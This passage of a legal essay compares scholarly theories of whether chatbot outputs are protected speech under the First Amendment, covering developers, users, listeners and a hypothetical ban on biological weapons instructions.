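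Salib argues that the developer isn't the speaker either. He contrasts chatbots with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. Its designer has something to say about totalitarianism and must make even the randomized scenes fit that message. A company that builds a chatbot wants it to be able to say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers probably have no views. It may also express opinions that its makers reject, and they wouldn't usually consider that a failure. Salib thinks it's a coincidence when an answer matches the company's opinion.

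Developers do influence their models, for instance by having people rate answers and training the model on the ratings. Salib compares this to raising a child. A mother who dislikes Aunt Jennifer teaches her child to be kind, and the child says, "I love Aunt Jennifer." The mother's teaching helped produce the sentence, but nobody would mistake it for her opinion. Salib thinks the same is true in law. If a state requires a web designer to serve gay couples, her parents can't challenge the law as a restriction on their own speech, even if they taught her the religious beliefs that make her object.

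The comparison understates a developer's control, since parents can't retrain a grown daughter or sell her answers. The daughter also has free speech rights of her own, so her words are still protected if a court rejects her parents' claim. But if a court rejects the developer's claim, there may be no other speaker to protect.

Salib gives the example of Amber, who asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't include. The mistake is Betty's, because Amber only asked for a poem. Someone who asks a chatbot for a haiku is in the same position as Amber. In Salib's view, a more detailed prompt rarely changes that, since the user still has to wait and see what the model writes.

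If Amber likes the poem and recites it in the street, she is speaking. Similarly, a user who posts an AI-written slogan adopts it as her own speech, but only after the model has produced it. Salib argues that a law against producing certain outputs doesn't regulate her speech because it applies before that point. One could reply that a user can't adopt a draft she never receives. Salib accepts that such a law burdens her, but he treats it as a restriction on a tool.

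The remaining possible speaker is the company. Salib argues that under *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), corporations have speech rights only because people do, so if no person at OpenAI can claim an answer as speech, OpenAI can't either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* similarly observes that in earlier corporate speech cases, companies carried out people's decisions about what to express, a premise that is harder to sustain with generative AI. This part of the argument depends entirely on whether Salib is right about developers.

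### Do training choices amount to a message?

EFF argues that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its creators. JD Supra's *Exploring First Amendment and Editorial Judgment Protections for Large Language Models* compares fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains an existing model, to Google's decisions about which search results to display. Both involve human judgment about what is relevant or appropriate.

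Salib replies that training gives a model values, knowledge or a style, which are all too general to be a message. A model trained to have Buddhist values will still produce text about the weather, mathematics and the Beatles, and a preference for Paul McCartney over John Lennon is neither Buddhist nor anti-Buddhist.

In *Hurley*, a case about a parade, the Supreme Court said that First Amendment protection doesn't depend on a "narrow, succinctly articulable message". An encyclopedia is also protected, even though it covers subjects its publisher knows nothing about. Salib could answer that people wrote the encyclopedia's articles, just as people marched in the parade. The lack of a human author is therefore a bigger problem for developers than the lack of a single message.

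Salib also concedes that training a model might be expressive, even if the model's later answers are not the trainer's speech. But he leans toward treating rating answers as quality control, like rejecting a faulty brake part in a factory.

This concession matters because a law about outputs often forces a developer to change its training, as the ban on criticizing a governor would. A ban on weapons instructions would also require retraining, but few developers would say they were expressing a view by letting their model give those instructions. Training choices are most plausibly expressive when they concern a model's opinions or character. That gives the developer a claim against laws that dictate those choices, but it doesn't make every answer the developer's speech.

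### What Salib leaves for listeners and tools

Salib gives AI outputs some protection because Americans may want to hear from a speaker who has no rights. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, in which the government refused to admit a Belgian Marxist. The statute singled out advocates of communism, but the Court required only a "legitimate and bona fide" reason.

Sunstein thinks *Kleindienst* was lenient because it concerned immigration. Salib responds with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court protected a foreign union organizer's speech because he already lived in the United States. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which journalists wanted to interview particular prisoners face to face. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, and the Court upheld California's ban because media attention had made some inmates influential and caused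 disciplinary problems.

Neither case fully refutes Sunstein's argument. Congress has more power to decide which foreigners may enter than to punish what residents say, which could explain the difference between *Kleindienst* and *Bridges*. Unlike a ban on particular AI answers, the rule in *Pell* applied regardless of what the prisoners wanted to say, and they could still write to reporters.

*Lamont* is harder for Salib because the readers won, although the senders were foreign governments. In a footnote, he interprets it as a privacy case, since the law made people identify themselves as readers of communist mail. The Court did rest its decision on the requirement to ask for the mail in writing, but it held that this requirement violated the addressee's First Amendment rights. A complete ban would seem to burden a reader even more.

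In Salib's other model, AI is a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, the test for content-neutral laws, to restrictions on such tools. This model fits proofreading, brainstorming, and an imaginary performance artist who spends a month saying only what an AI tells her through an earpiece. Volokh and his coauthors, by contrast, would fully protect AI as a tool for speaking.

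### A law against biological weapons instructions

Suppose Congress prohibits the release of any model that gives usable instructions for making a pandemic virus when testers ask. Users often find ways around a model's safety training, so the law also covers instructions for less dangerous pathogens. Salib calls this extra coverage a "buffer zone". His own example is a law on chemical weapons that also covers tear gas and rat poison.

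If a court treated the instructions as speech by a speaker without rights, the government would need only a legitimate reason for the law. Preventing a pandemic is clearly one, so the court would probably uphold the whole law, including the buffer zone.

If the court treated the model as a tool, it would apply intermediate scrutiny. Salib expects the law to survive that scrutiny as long as it targets real help with dangerous pathogens and leaves general questions about biology alone. Users could still write by any other means and use the model for almost everything else.

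One difficulty is that intermediate scrutiny normally applies to laws that apply regardless of content, but officials would have to read an answer to know whether this law covered it. Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld a zoning law for adult cinemas because the city wanted to prevent crime, not suppress the films. But the city was worried about crime in the surrounding neighborhood, while weapons instructions are dangerous because of what they teach the reader.

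If AI outputs were fully protected speech, the law would face strict scrutiny. Salib accepts that a narrow ban on the most dangerous instructions might survive, but he thinks the buffer zone might make the law too broad. A court could instead apply the incitement test, which would be even harder to meet because the developer didn't intend to help a terrorist and an answer given during testing doesn't threaten imminent harm.

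Full protection may be less of an obstacle to regulation than Salib fears. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even though it accepted that the ban restricted speech based on its content. The case involved people who knowingly helped such groups, so it doesn't settle what rules may apply before a model's release. But it suggests that Congress could ban the most dangerous instructions even if AI outputs were protected. Whether outputs are protected would matter more for the buffer zone.

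### Must a speaker know what he said?

In *Speech Certainty*, two California lawyers, Austin and Levy (2025), reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They argue that words are speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. They cite dictionaries from the time of the First Amendment that defined speech as the outward expression of thoughts. They add that people then could only speak, write or print, and always knew what words they had produced.

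Austin and Levy's main examples are imaginary websites meant to publish only pictures of plums. One programmer writes a rule that accepts any picture that is at least 70% purple, and she expects 78% of those pictures to show plums. Another trains a model that identifies plums correctly 88% of the time. Austin and Levy would protect the first site's selection because its programmer knows exactly what rule the software follows, but not the second site's, because its programmer can't fully explain the rules her model has learned.

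The second site therefore loses protection even though it carries out its programmer's wishes better. The first programmer also doesn't know what any particular picture shows, and it could be an eggplant. So Austin and Levy's test seems to depend on whether she knows the rule, which is different from knowing what she said.

They are stricter than Salib about listeners. They compare the output of a machine-learning model to wind in the trees, though they admit that the output is a much closer question. People may enjoy the sound and find meaning in it, but they can't use the First Amendment to stop the government from cutting down the forest. A listener's right to receive speech doesn't apply when there is no speech. *Lamont* doesn't contradict this, because people wrote the propaganda in that case.

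The comparison to the wind is weak because AI, unlike the wind, can answer a voter's question about a candidate. FIRE warns that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell users. This objection is stronger against Austin and Levy than against Salib, who would at least require the government to have a legitimate reason.

### Must a speaker mean something?

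In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), David Atkinson of the University of Texas and Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison of the Allen Institute for AI agree with Austin and Levy but add that speech requires intention. They point out that a black armband worn in protest is speech, while a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor is not, because nobody meant anything by it. They argue that intention requires sentience and self-awareness, which they say models lack, and that a protected speaker must also be human.

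They add that developers don't intend any particular answer and often disown their models' outputs. Google, for example, says that Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views. But a newspaper can print a similar disclaimer beside an opinion column without losing its right to publish the column.

The comparison with scraps of cloth also overlooks that developers intend their models to produce sentences people will understand and use, even if they don't intend any particular sentence. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an output may be speech if the developer directs the model to produce it, though a minor filter isn't enough. They therefore disagree with Volokh and his coauthors partly about how much direction a developer must give.

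They also argue that generative AI can't make significant innovations, which is no longer true. But their legal argument doesn't depend on this, since a system could make a discovery without intending to communicate anything.

Atkinson and colleagues agree with Austin and Levy that users have no speech right to receive AI outputs, but they would apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny to laws likely to interfere with what users themselves later say. In practice, this could protect users more than Salib's listening model, which requires only a legitimate reason for the law.

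The three theories differ on whether a law could bar chatbots from criticizing a governor. Austin and Levy would give a chatbot's readers no First Amendment claim. Salib is unsure, because the Court upheld a viewpoint-based law in *Kleindienst*, but that ruling may be limited to immigration and national security. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that other constitutional rules would prevent such viewpoint discrimination, including the principle of government neutrality that Lessig takes from *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). In that case, the Court held that a city could not single out fighting words on disfavored subjects, even though fighting words are generally unprotected. But fighting words are still speech, so it is unclear why *R.A.V.* would apply to AI outputs if they are not speech at all.

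### Where Armijo fits

Armijo's published work supports the first step of Salib's argument, that a model has no rights of its own. It conflicts with the premise of the second step, that no person writes the rules a trained model follows, because Armijo traces every algorithm to human authors. But Armijo was discussing social media moderation, which Salib treats as a separate question.

Armijo's view therefore conflicts most clearly with Austin and Levy's. He holds that a platform speaks when its AI removes a post, while they say it doesn't if the AI has learned its own rules.

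The rest of the comparison is inference. Armijo doesn't think a speaker needs a particular message, so he would probably reject Salib's main reason for denying developers protection. He might still accept part of Salib's conclusion, because his theory covers expressive choices but not their results. Salib similarly allows that training may be expressive even when the model's answers are not.

Armijo would probably give users more protection than Salib does. Salib thinks a user normally speaks only when she adopts the finished text, whereas Armijo's discussion of Burroughs suggests that her choice of method may already count as speech. But Armijo's criticism of listener-based theories suggests less protection for people who only read a chatbot's answers, which may bring his view closer to Austin and Levy's.

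Armijo would probably accept a narrow ban on biological weapons instructions, since he leaves most speech used to commit a crime outside the First Amendment. He would find the buffer zone harder to accept because he complains that AI filters remove too much speech, and he would probably object to it if he considered the less dangerous answers it covers to be speech.
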